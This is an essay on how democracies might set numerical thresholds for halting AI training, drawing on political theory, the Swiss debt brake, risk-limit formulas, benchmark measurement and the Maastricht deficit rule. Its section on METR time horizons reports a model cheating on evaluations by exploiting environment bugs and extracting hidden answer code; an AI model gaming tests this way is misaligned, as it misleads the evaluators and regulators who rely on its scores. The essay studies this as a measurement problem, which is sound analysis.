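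Suppose a legislature adopts a halt in 2027, and by 2032 most voters think the threshold is too strict. The cost of the halt and the developers' lobbying may have worn them down, in which case they resemble Ulysses pulling at the ropes. Or researchers may have found that the danger was smaller than people feared, or voters may have come to care more about new medicines. The halt binds them either way, and they would probably disagree about which explanation was correct.

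Waldron mainly objected to the power of courts to overrule legislatures. He thinks a majority vote among elected representatives is a respectable way to decide things when people disagree. His objection therefore has little force against a halt that Congress can repeal, but it is strong against one that hardly anybody can change. This is a problem for the defence, because a halt that is hard to change is also the better solution to Kydland and Prescott's problem.

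### Choosing before anyone knows who will lose

In *The Reason of Rules*, the economists Brennan and Buchanan (1985) argue that people with opposed interests can agree on rules in advance even when they would never agree on particular decisions. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in the support price of milk, but he might accept a general rule that stopped politicians from interfering with any prices, because he cannot easily tell whether he would gain or lose from it.

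The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for anyone to predict how it will affect them. Brennan and Buchanan call this a veil of uncertainty, and think it leads self-interested people towards rules they could live with whatever happened to them. They imagine a lottery whose winner may imprison anybody for as long as he likes. Almost everyone would reject it, even though everyone has the same chance of winning. The philosopher John Rawls had earlier asked people to imagine that they did not know who they were, whereas Brennan and Buchanan's argument assumes only that people cannot see the future.

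A halt adopted long before any company came near the threshold would fit this account quite well. A citizen would not know whether she would be the patient waiting for a delayed medicine or a victim of the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent, so she might reasonably choose the rule that avoided the worst outcome. If the legislature waited until a particular company was about to cross the threshold, everyone would know whose business was at stake.

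With the proposals now in circulation, however, people can already tell a good deal about who would be affected and how. The draft treaty's limit is lower than what DeepSeek-R1 needed, so it would immediately constrain well-known companies. Someone with a terminal illness can also work out what a ten-year delay would mean for her.

Brennan and Buchanan also set a demanding standard, treating a set of rules as legitimate if it could have come out of general agreement. A narrow vote in Congress falls short of that, though they allow that everyone might agree to let majorities decide certain questions. Their argument is a good reason to set a threshold early, but it doesn't settle whether a particular threshold is fair.

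### Keeping some decisions away from elections

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) defends depoliticization, arguing that politicians' interest in re-election makes them unreliable judges of some questions. The clearest case is drawing constituency boundaries. Many countries give this task to an electoral commission, which has to justify its decisions by guidelines that all sides accepted, while parliament keeps ultimate control at a distance.

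He sees similar trouble wherever popular passion or well-organised lobbies can win elections. As governor of Massachusetts, Michael Dukakis kept criminal sentences fairly light, and the state's crime figures compared favourably with those elsewhere. When he ran for president in 1988, his opponent George Bush drew attention to a terrible crime by a Massachusetts prisoner on furlough, and Dukakis arguably lost the initiative in the campaign. Lobbying is less visible, but if a policy helps many people a little and harms a few people a lot, the few have more reason to organise and can do so more easily.

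These pressures could push AI policy in opposite directions. A halt might make everyone modestly safer but cost a few companies a fortune, so those companies would lobby hardest. After one frightening accident, a politician might win votes by demanding a halt that the evidence did not support. A threshold agreed in calmer times would offer some protection against both pressures.

Pettit concedes that this is undemocratic if democracy means rule by the collective will of the people. He prefers a conception in which government should follow the considerations that people accept as relevant in public argument. On this view, elections help find policies that those considerations support, but people also need a way to challenge policies that serve only a faction. He compares citizens to newspaper editors, who do not write the articles but can reject or amend them, which makes the writers take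 more care.

Pettit's argument is hard to use in defence of a purely automatic halt, because his commissions deliberate and give reasons, and he wants courts, tribunals and ombudsmen to hear objections. By his standard, a patient or a company would need somewhere to argue, with some prospect of success, that the threshold was wrong.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is more reluctant to take decisions away from politicians. Voters can sack a government but cannot sack an independent regulator. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, would therefore let legislatures hand a task to an independent agency only if:

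- the public has broadly settled what it wants the agency to achieve,
- politicians would have trouble keeping a promise to pursue that goal themselves, and
- the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or basic values.

Expertise alone does not justify letting an expert body decide, because the body could instead advise a politician publicly and leave the decision to them. The legislature should also hold a public debate and then set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. Tucker's examples of vague objectives include the instruction to America's Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety".

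An AI halt meets the second condition, for the reason given in the data-centre example. Whether it meets the first is doubtful, because many people may want AI to be safe without having decided how much they would give up for it. The third depends on who sets the threshold, since any threshold trades some people's losses against other people's risks. A technical body that set it would be making the kind of decision that Tucker would reserve for elected politicians. The arrangement is much easier to defend if a legislature sets the threshold and the body only measures training runs against it.

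The more precisely lawmakers define the limit, the less room they leave for unelected officials to apply their own values. This partly reverses the critics' argument that a precise number takes politics out of the decision. A legislature that told a regulator to stop "unacceptably dangerous" training would leave most of the political choices to the regulator. To limit that discretion, lawmakers would also have to specify some of the measuring method, as Wagner's example of toxic chemicals suggests.

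### A formula that Swiss voters approved

On 2 December 2001, Swiss voters decided whether to add a rule on public spending, known as the debt brake, to their constitution. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesbeschluss über eine Schuldenbremse* (2001) contains the text they voted on. The rule requires the federal government to keep its spending and revenue in balance over time. The spending ceiling in each budget depends on expected revenue and the state of the economy. Parliament can raise the ceiling for exceptional needs if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees. If actual spending exceeds the ceiling, later budgets must make up the difference.

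The formula that puts this into practice is

*spending ceiling = expected revenue × k*

where *k* is the economy's trend output divided by its expected output. If the economy is about 2 percent below trend, *k* is about 1.02. With expected revenue of 60 billion francs, the government could then budget for 61.2 billion of spending and a deficit of 1.2 billion. In a boom *k* falls below one and the government has to budget for a surplus.

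The campaign raised many of the arguments in this debate. According to *Souverän will dauerhaftes Gleichgewicht der Bundesfinanzen* (Dubach 2010), opponents, including the Social Democrats, the Greens and the trade union federation, objected that a mathematical formula would replace political decisions. They also called the rule one-sided because it prevented extra spending but allowed tax cuts. The government, the centre-right parties and business groups replied that the brake would stop debt from rising further and becoming an unreasonable burden on future generations.

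Swiss voters approved the rule by 1,472,259 votes to 265,090, with a majority in every canton, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 2. Dezember 2001* (2002). The yes vote was 84.7 percent on a turnout of 37.8 percent, and about 31 percent of all eligible voters voted for the rule. Dubach reports that even among Social Democrat sympathisers, two-thirds voted yes.

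The Swiss debt brake is about as strong an example as a defender of pre-agreed rules could hope for. Opponents told voters that a formula would take over from politics, and voters chose the formula by more than five to one. Mosler and Schaltegger (2024) have good grounds for calling it democratic in the title of their article, *The Swiss Debt Brake Is Democratic, Strict, Transparent, and Binding*.

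However, the constitutional text contains no equation and leaves the details to a statute. Parliament held its final vote on that statute in June 2001, on the same day it approved the amendment. Voters who liked the principle but wanted a different way of adjusting for recessions could not say so on the ballot. It is also unclear how closely voters studied the proposal. Hessami, an economist who examined 153 Swiss federal referendums between 1978 and 2010, estimated that the share of yes votes first rises with the number of subjects in a proposal and then falls. If complexity itself affects the vote, a large majority for a technical proposal does not necessarily mean that voters endorsed its details.

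Beljean and Geier (2013), in *The Swiss Debt Brake*, report that the rule first applied to the 2003 budget and that federal deficits then turned into surpluses. Applying the rule has still required government decisions. In 2023 the deficit was 0.7 billion francs, more than the formula allowed. The government charged the structural part, 0.4 billion, to an account that tracks compliance, where better years had left a surplus of 20.1 billion at the end of 2023, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Debt brake*. 2023 was also the fourth year in a row with exceptional spending outside the normal ceiling, first for the COVID-19 pandemic and then for people fleeing Ukraine. The Ukraine costs return to the ordinary budget from 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake*. The Swiss Federal Audit Office says that when larger structural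 deficits appear in the long-term plans, the government decides whether to prepare a savings package.

An AI halt is harder to defend than the debt brake for two reasons. The Swiss formula fixes only the total, so politicians still argue every year about whether to spend it on farms or railways, whereas a halt fixes the outcome itself and leaves much less to argue about once training stops. Mistakes are also easier to correct in Switzerland, because a government that spends too much one year can spend less the next. No later adjustment could undo a catastrophe that a loose threshold had allowed, or the death of a patient because of a strict one.

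### What a halt would need for this defence to work

Kydland and Prescott's argument works just as well for a dictator as for a parliament. A king who reliably stopped every dangerous training run would have solved their problem completely. To defend a halt as a democratic choice, its supporters need four further conditions:

1. The public or its elected representatives adopted the rule.
2. They published their reasons for it.
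3. The people whom the rule binds had a say.
4. Later voters or their representatives can change it.

A pre-agreed rule can be a democratic choice without a referendum. Germany adopted its debt brake through parliament alone, and representative democracies make most of their laws that way. But a threshold that a company writes into its internal policy is not a democratic choice, even if the number is sensible.

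Published reasons matter because people cannot act as Pettit's editors without knowing what they are editing. For a halt, lawmakers would have to explain the trade-off as well as the engineering. Besides stating that dangerous abilities might appear at roughly 10^24 operations, they would have to explain why they preferred that limit to one ten times higher, and who they expected to lose by it.

The third condition answers Elster's objection, but AI makes it hard to satisfy. An American statute would mostly bind companies whose owners and employees can vote or lobby in the United States, but it would also delay products for patients abroad, who can do neither. No procedure can give everyone affected a vote, so a defender of the rule probably has to settle for giving a say to those the law directly restricts and a hearing to the rest.

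Waldron's objection makes the fourth condition necessary, but that condition conflicts with the reason for having a binding rule. The conflict is less severe if the rule can be changed, but only slowly. Sweden, for example, amends its constitution by two votes of parliament with a general election in between. Under a similar procedure, a developer with an expensive idle data centre could not win a quick exemption, but voters who had changed their minds could lift the halt within a few years.

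If the threshold turned out to be too loose, a slow procedure for changing it would be dangerous. Lawmakers could therefore make the threshold quick to tighten and slow to relax. They would then be deciding that an unnecessary halt is a less serious mistake than a missed one, and people who expect to lose from a halt could fairly demand a vote on that decision too.

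## Which value choices a halt formula contains

A legislature that would rather halt AI training unnecessarily than miss a real danger still has to decide how many unnecessary halts it would accept to avoid one catastrophe. Its answer determines how likely the danger must be before training stops. Deciding which harms to count, what to compare them with and how to test a model also involves value choices.

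### How likely the danger must be

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability *p* that a planned model would be dangerous. She can make two mistakes. If she halts the run and the model would have been safe, society loses *H*, which includes the developer's investment and whatever the model would have done for people. If she allows the run and the model is dangerous, society loses *D*. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H* and continuing has an expected cost of *pD*, so halting is better when

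*pD > (1 − p)H*, which means *p > H/(H + D)*

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless halt, the regulator should stop the run once the probability of danger passes 1 percent. If it is 999 times as bad, she should stop at 0.1 percent. Two regulators who agree that the probability is 0.5 percent could therefore disagree about whether to halt without either being wrong about the model.

A halt has costs even when the danger is real, so *D* should be the harm from the catastrophe minus the cost of the halt that would have prevented it. If the halt costs the same whether or not the danger is real, the line is the cost of the halt divided by the harm from the catastrophe. The calculation assumes that a halt always prevents the catastrophe. If a halt would prevent only half of the catastrophes, because other countries kept training, the line would double.

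The threshold in a halt formula depends heavily on whose losses count. Suppose a halt would delay medicines that could have saved 8 million people (an invented figure), and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Someone who counts only those deaths should halt when the probability of catastrophe reaches 0.1 percent. Someone who also counts future generations, and expects a hundred future people for each person alive today, should halt at about 0.001 percent. Medical researchers could improve the estimate of deaths from the delay, but they could not settle whether people who may never exist should count as much as patients alive today. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list the value of future generations, human life and the environment among the judgements that make it hard to agree on an acceptable level of risk.

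Someone also has to estimate *H*. Maritime regulators faced a similar problem in working out how much benefit to society justifies the risk of one death. They took a ratio from aviation, which has a good safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues object that this would work badly for AI, because revenue may leave out benefits such as basic scientific advances. A regulator who used lost revenue to measure what society loses from a halt would probably underestimate the loss.

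Sometimes the value choice makes little practical difference. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. At that probability, the formula supports a halt if extinction would be more than nine times as bad as a needless halt, which few opponents of their treaty would deny. Opponents could more plausibly dispute the 10 percent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. But someone who thinks the chance of extinction is closer to 0.01 percent needs a fairly precise view of how much worse extinction would be than a needless halt to decide whether to support one.

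### Scattered deaths and extinction

Regulators in many industries limit the risk to any one person to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. If AI imposed that risk on each of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year.

An expected 8,000 deaths a year could mean 8,000 people dying in separate accidents. It could also mean that AI kills nobody in a normal year but has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so both would pass or fail the same limit on individual risk.

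Many people would still consider the extinction risk worse because extinction would leave no one to find out what went wrong, raise children or carry on with whatever the dead cared about, as people could after scattered accidents. Others might consider the scattered deaths worse because about 800,000 of them would actually happen over a century, whereas the chance of extinction in that time would be only about one in 10,000. They might think it wrong to sacrifice so many people to prevent something that will probably never occur. The two groups could agree on every probability and still want different rules.

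Regulators often deal with this by setting a separate limit on societal risk, meaning the risk that a single event kills a group of people. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit, as Koessler and colleagues report it, allows an accident that kills 10 × *N* people a yearly probability of at most

*10⁻⁵/N²*

The Dutch formula caps the annual probability of an accident that kills 10 people at one in 100,000, and of one that kills 1,000 at one in a billion. By dividing by *N*², where *N* is the number of deaths, the Dutch treat a death in a large accident as worse than a death in a small one. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would divide by *N* instead, and would tolerate the larger accident at one in 10 million. If someone extended the Dutch formula to an accident that killed 8 billion people, the limit would be about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. No developer could show that a model was that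 safe, so the formula would in effect ban any model that could conceivably cause extinction.

Countries and industries differ greatly in how much societal risk they allow. According to a review cited by Koessler and colleagues, British limits on transporting dangerous substances allow a one-in-a-million yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels allow one in 100 billion. The activities have different benefits, which may justify some of this 100,000-fold gap, but someone had to decide how much extra risk those benefits justify.

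Limits from other industries are also easy to misapply. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. If AI exposed everyone in the world to a risk at the upper limit, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. The limit makes more sense for a power station, which puts far fewer people at risk.

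Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year at this limit would have about a nine-in-a-million chance of such a failure, although the hourly limit looks a thousand times stricter than one in a million.

### What the limit covers

An AI risk limit could apply per training run, per company or per year. If each run may carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe and developers carry out 20 runs a year, the public faces a yearly risk of about 20 in a million. The American authorities considered how risks add up when they changed their rocket-launch rules. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the combined risk, close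 to the old total of 90 in a million.

The period over which harm is counted matters too. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A terrorist group that started with a model's help this year might not kill anyone until after the period ended, and the model would pass.

Somebody must also choose which harms count. Deaths are easier to count than discrimination or disinformation, so regulators may be tempted to count only deaths. Koessler and colleagues also discuss counting only harm that comes directly from developing or using the model, which would leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI. There are practical reasons for this limit, since almost anything could be an indirect effect of a general-purpose technology, but those workers might reasonably object to having their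 losses excluded.

People who agree on the harm may still disagree about the baseline. Terrorists could attempt a biological attack without AI, so it seems unfair to attribute the whole risk to a model. Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer to limit the marginal risk, which is the increase the model causes. They would state that increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

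Suppose the chance of a successful biological attack next year is 1 percent in a world without AI, 1.5 percent with the models already on the market, and 1.6 percent if a new model joins them. (These numbers are invented.) A law halts a new model if the increase in this chance exceeds 0.5 percentage points. Measured against a world without AI, the increase is 0.6 points, so the developer must stop. Measured against today's world, the increase is only 0.1 points, so the developer may proceed. Ten more models like it could then proceed under the same rule, and the chance of an attack would be more than twice what it was before AI.

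Better forecasting wouldn't settle which baseline to use. A developer can argue that it shouldn't have to answer for risks its competitors created, while members of the public can argue that they have to live with the total risk. Koessler and colleagues also ask whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to build. If it did, each company could justify its own recklessness by pointing to how reckless the others would be.

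### Eleven hours by one count and 71 by another

Because risk estimates for AI are unreliable, a legislature might use a capability threshold instead. It could base the threshold on the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it would be expected to succeed half the time. Length is the time a skilled person would need for the task, and the model usually works several times faster. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

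Imagine a law that stops a developer from training a model further once its 50 percent time horizon reaches 40 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating, for METR, means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR tried three ways of handling the cheating:

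| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Above the 40-hour trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's abilities. It had warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, so it could not reliably determine whether a model had reached a 40-hour trigger.

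Some of the uncertainty is factual. Nobody knows how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done on the long tasks without cheating, and METR could find out more by fixing the bugs and rerunning the tests. But whether cheating should count also depends on what the law is for. If lawmakers worry that AI will do skilled people's work, a model that cheats has not shown that it can do that work. If they worry about AI escaping human control, the ability to find and exploit a weakness in its surroundings may be what they fear. Yet under METR's standard method, each additional cheating attempt lowers the model's score and moves it further from a halt.

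Lawmakers would also need to choose a success rate. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and the time horizon for a success rate *p* is

*h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)*

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For an 80 percent success rate, the part in brackets is one quarter. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of almost 12 hours. Figures in a March post by METR (2026) imply that its 80 percent horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. With a trigger of two hours, the choice between 50 and 80 percent would have decided whether Anthropic had to stop.

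The appropriate success rate depends on how the model could do harm. An employer would want an assistant that rarely failed, but a criminal who can try a hundred times without being caught needs only one success. Even an 80 percent horizon therefore greatly understates what the model can do for him. Applying the formula to Opus 4.6 at a 10 percent success rate gives a horizon of roughly 480 hours, but that figure is little more than a guess because METR's set contained no task longer than 30 hours. A 99 percent horizon is also hard to measure, and METR does not report one because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

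Other choices are more purely technical but can still determine whether a halt happens. Excluding the tasks METR had made public would have cut Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, because the real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and raised its estimated horizon. A developer could therefore have delayed a halt by making its model more reliable at trivial tasks.

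The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. For some tasks, METR's researchers had to estimate how long a person would take, and METR thinks about 80 percent of those estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. A task estimated at 8 hours might take a person anywhere from 2 to 32 hours.

How much progress a doubling of the time horizon represents can depend on the starting horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A law that required new safeguards after every tenfold increase would treat those two steps as equal.

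METR has changed the set of tasks more than once. In January, METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimates shifted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a further update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. So a model could be far ahead on coding and still do badly at work that requires judgement.

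In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the problem is general. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. If he is right, a halt based on benchmark scores would come earlier than the model's practical abilities justify. Whether someone welcomes that may depend on how they weigh a margin of safety against a delayed product.

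### How the test setup changes a score

Testing a model requires software, called a harness, that passes it the questions and carries out its answers. The harness can affect the score as much as the model does.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. With the Standard harness, the model has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also lets it keep its earlier private reasoning and summarise long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for it.

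ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and between 96.7 and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. If a law halted training at 80 percent, Astra would be below the limit at every effort level with the Standard harness and above it at every level with the Provider Adapter.

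GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar case to Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when engineers turned on the same two features. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but its explanation is plausible. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and eventually dropped its oldest moves from view, so the model had to keep working out the game again.

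ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer made for it. If a halt depends on the score, the choice of harness is a choice between treating companies equally and being cautious. People will use the model with its developer's tools, so a cautious regulator would test it that way. But a company with excellent tools could then face a halt while a competitor with an equally capable model and worse tools did not.

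Careless comparisons could also mislead the people who set the threshold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake. A legislator who read those reports would have thought AI had improved much more in a few months than it had.

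### When the estimate falls on both sides of the line

Testers usually report a range as well as a single figure, so a halt formula has to specify which part of the range counts. For example, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in a November 2026 study that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

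Suppose a law required a halt once the speed of progress had doubled. If the law used the central estimate, Anthropic would be almost exactly at the threshold. If regulators had to be confident that the speed had doubled, they would use the low end of the range, and Anthropic could continue. If Anthropic had to show that the speed had not doubled, regulators would use the high end, and the company would have to stop. Statisticians can calculate the range, but they cannot tell a legislature who should bear the burden of proof. That depends on how the legislature weighs a needless halt against a missed danger, which is again the comparison between *H* and *D*.

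A similar argument is already under way about a real threshold, the one in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. METR itself warned that the measurements cover tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement.

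### Why the draft treaty stops at 10^24

A compute threshold avoids most of these problems because nobody has to judge whether cheating occurred, but someone still has to choose the number. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft treaty uses 10^24 operations.

The team would rather limit capabilities directly. It wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. Setting the limit too low would give up a great deal of value, and setting it too high would be very dangerous. The team says that "nobody knows" how high is too high.

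Researchers can predict fairly well how more computation improves a model's ability to predict text, but only if the algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. They would also have to connect that ability to what the model can do in the real world. OpenAI's proposed perplexity tiers have the same weakness.

MIRI argues from caution, saying that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should slam on the brakes. It therefore chose a limit below the computation used for today's leading models, even though it does not think those models are dangerous yet. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars.

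The analogy is persuasive partly because a driver loses so little by braking. In the formula's terms, *H* is tiny and *D* is the driver's life. A halt that could last for decades would sacrifice far more, and if a passenger needed to get to hospital, the driver might reasonably slow down instead of stopping. The analogy also assumes that there is a cliff. MIRI's argument that uncertainty is no excuse for rushing ahead is sound, but it does not justify choosing 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. The team concedes that it is gambling that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much computation. It is not committed to the number and wants treaty negotiators to examine the choice much more closely.

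MIRI also considered how easy the limit would be to enforce. Inspectors could spot a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips much more easily than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips. A higher limit would probably also mean inspecting fewer small companies. The team gave these advantages little weight because it was more worried about superintelligence. Someone more worried about government surveillance could accept all of its technical claims and still prefer the higher limit.

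People with different aims might agree on the same limit. MIRI notes that someone concerned about unemployment might want to prevent any model better than today's, because small improvements could put many people out of work. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and expects the dangerous level to be above today's models, but it doesn't know how far above. Both could vote for a limit of 10^24. If researchers later showed that models ten times larger posed no threat to human survival, MIRI, but not the person worried about jobs, would have a reason to raise the limit.

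### What better measurement would settle

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs that anyone who sets a risk threshold systematically has to make:

- how to weigh the harms of an activity against its benefits
- how far the cost of reducing the risk should count
- how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid missing a real danger

The examples above mostly concern the first and third. Regulators in several industries handle the second by setting two limits on risk. Above the higher limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For AI, such a rule might let a developer whose risk falls between the limits continue if it paid for better security and more testing, but someone would have to decide how large a disproportion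 counts as gross.

AI companies acknowledge these trade-offs too. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that setting risk thresholds will require "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs". The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts and consulted the public, says it remains unclear which thresholds are appropriate or how to set them.

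More research would help with some of the disagreements but not with others:

| Dispute | What better measurement could do |
|---|---|
| How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete honestly | Settle it, with longer tasks and fewer bugs to exploit |
| How much computation it takes to train a superintelligence | Narrow the range, although the only conclusive test would be to train one |
| Whether cheating on a test should count towards a halt | Show whether cheating predicts dangerous behaviour, but not which dangers the law should address |
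| What a halt would cost | Estimate the delayed medicines and lost income, but not how to weigh one against the other |
| Which baseline to use for marginal risk | Measure the risk against each baseline, but not choose between them |
| Whether extinction is worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths | Nothing |

Someone could also reject the whole calculation. The formula *H/(H + D)* adds up losses regardless of who agreed to bear them. A person who believes that nobody may expose others to a risk of extinction without their consent would not accept a 0.1 percent chance just because the expected benefits were large. She might have similar doubts about a halt that sacrificed some patients to protect everyone else. Koessler and colleagues note that using numerical risk limits tends to mean judging actions by their effect on general welfare, though regulators can make room for fairness,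 for example by setting stricter limits near schools and hospitals. They add that people who choose such criteria rarely state the ethical view behind them.

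## Whether fixed numbers conceal choices or expose them

A careful reader may still be able to find the value choices in a threshold. Nobody can test this on formula-based AI halts yet, but governments have set numerical thresholds in other fields for decades, and people have argued about some of them for nearly as long.

Four examples of fixed numbers are the European Union's limit on budget deficits, the one-in-a-million cancer risk in American regulation, the safety goals for American nuclear power stations, and the infection rate at which Germany imposed COVID restrictions in 2021. For each number, the questions are whether the people who set it stated the value choices in it, whether anyone outside the expert body contested it, and whether it changed as a result.

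### Three percent of GDP

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 prepared twelve European countries for a common currency. It came with two reference values. The Bundesbank's *Maastricht deficit and debt level* gives them as a government deficit of 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) and government debt of 60 percent of GDP.

The 3 percent figure was about ten years old by then. Guy Abeille, who was a young official in the French finance ministry when it was chosen, explained its origin to newspapers in 2010 and 2012. The economist Mitchell translates parts of his account in *Options for Europe*. In 1981 the new president, François Mitterrand, wanted a simple rule that sounded like economics to help him refuse ministers who asked for more money. Officials expected the next year's deficit to exceed 100 billion francs. Abeille and his colleagues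 thought a limit of 1 or 2 percent of GDP would be too tight, saw that the forecasts came to about 3 percent, and chose that figure in less than an hour. Abeille said they did it "without any theoretical reflection" and liked the number partly because it recalled the Trinity.

Mitchell opposes the rule, and Abeille was telling a good story about himself almost thirty years later. The German broadcaster DW dates the assignment to 1982, while ENSAE's *Economy Finance Breakfast with Guy Abeille*, an announcement from the school where he trained, dates it to 1981. Still, nobody seems to defend a grander origin. In *Maastricht values*, a largely sympathetic account, the senior economic officials Buti and Gaspar (2021) concede that the two reference values have "no solid ground in either theory or empirical evidence" and add that nobody ever claimed otherwise. They recall that 60 percent was close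 to the average debt of the negotiating countries.

Buti and Gaspar do show that the two numbers fit together. If *b* is a country's debt as a share of GDP, *d* its deficit as a share of GDP, and *g* the growth rate of GDP including inflation, then each year

*change in b = d − g × b*

At the time, 5 percent was a reasonable guess for *g*. With debt at 60 percent, that growth lowers the debt ratio by 3 points a year and a 3 percent deficit raises it by 3 points, so the ratio stays constant. But a deficit of 2 percent would also hold debt steady at 40 percent, and a deficit of 4 percent would hold it steady at 80. The German finance minister Theo Waigel later recommended a deficit limit of 1 percent, according to CVCE's *The Stability and Growth Pact*. At the same growth rate, that would have brought debt down towards 20 percent. The equation doesn't determine which pair to choose, because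 that depends on how much today's taxpayers should pay for and how much they may leave to later ones.

The limit also treats all borrowing alike, whether it pays for a bridge or a pension. Buti and Gaspar report that governments under pressure to reduce their deficits often cut public investment. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it makes no exception for investment, and can object to that.

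The treaty's drafters never claimed that economics had produced the number, so they did not engage in what Wagner calls a science charade. Some concealment had occurred earlier, though, in the choice of unit. Abeille recalled that the finance minister preferred to speak of a deficit of 2.6 percent because 100 billion francs sounded huge.

People outside the finance ministries have contested the limit ever since. *Strategic Lessons from the Maastricht Criteria* (Heinemann, 2000) described the view that both numbers were arbitrary as widely held. In 2002 Romano Prodi, president of the European Commission, which had to enforce the rules, called them stupid. In 2003, when France and Germany were both over the limit, the EU's finance ministers suspended the procedure against them.

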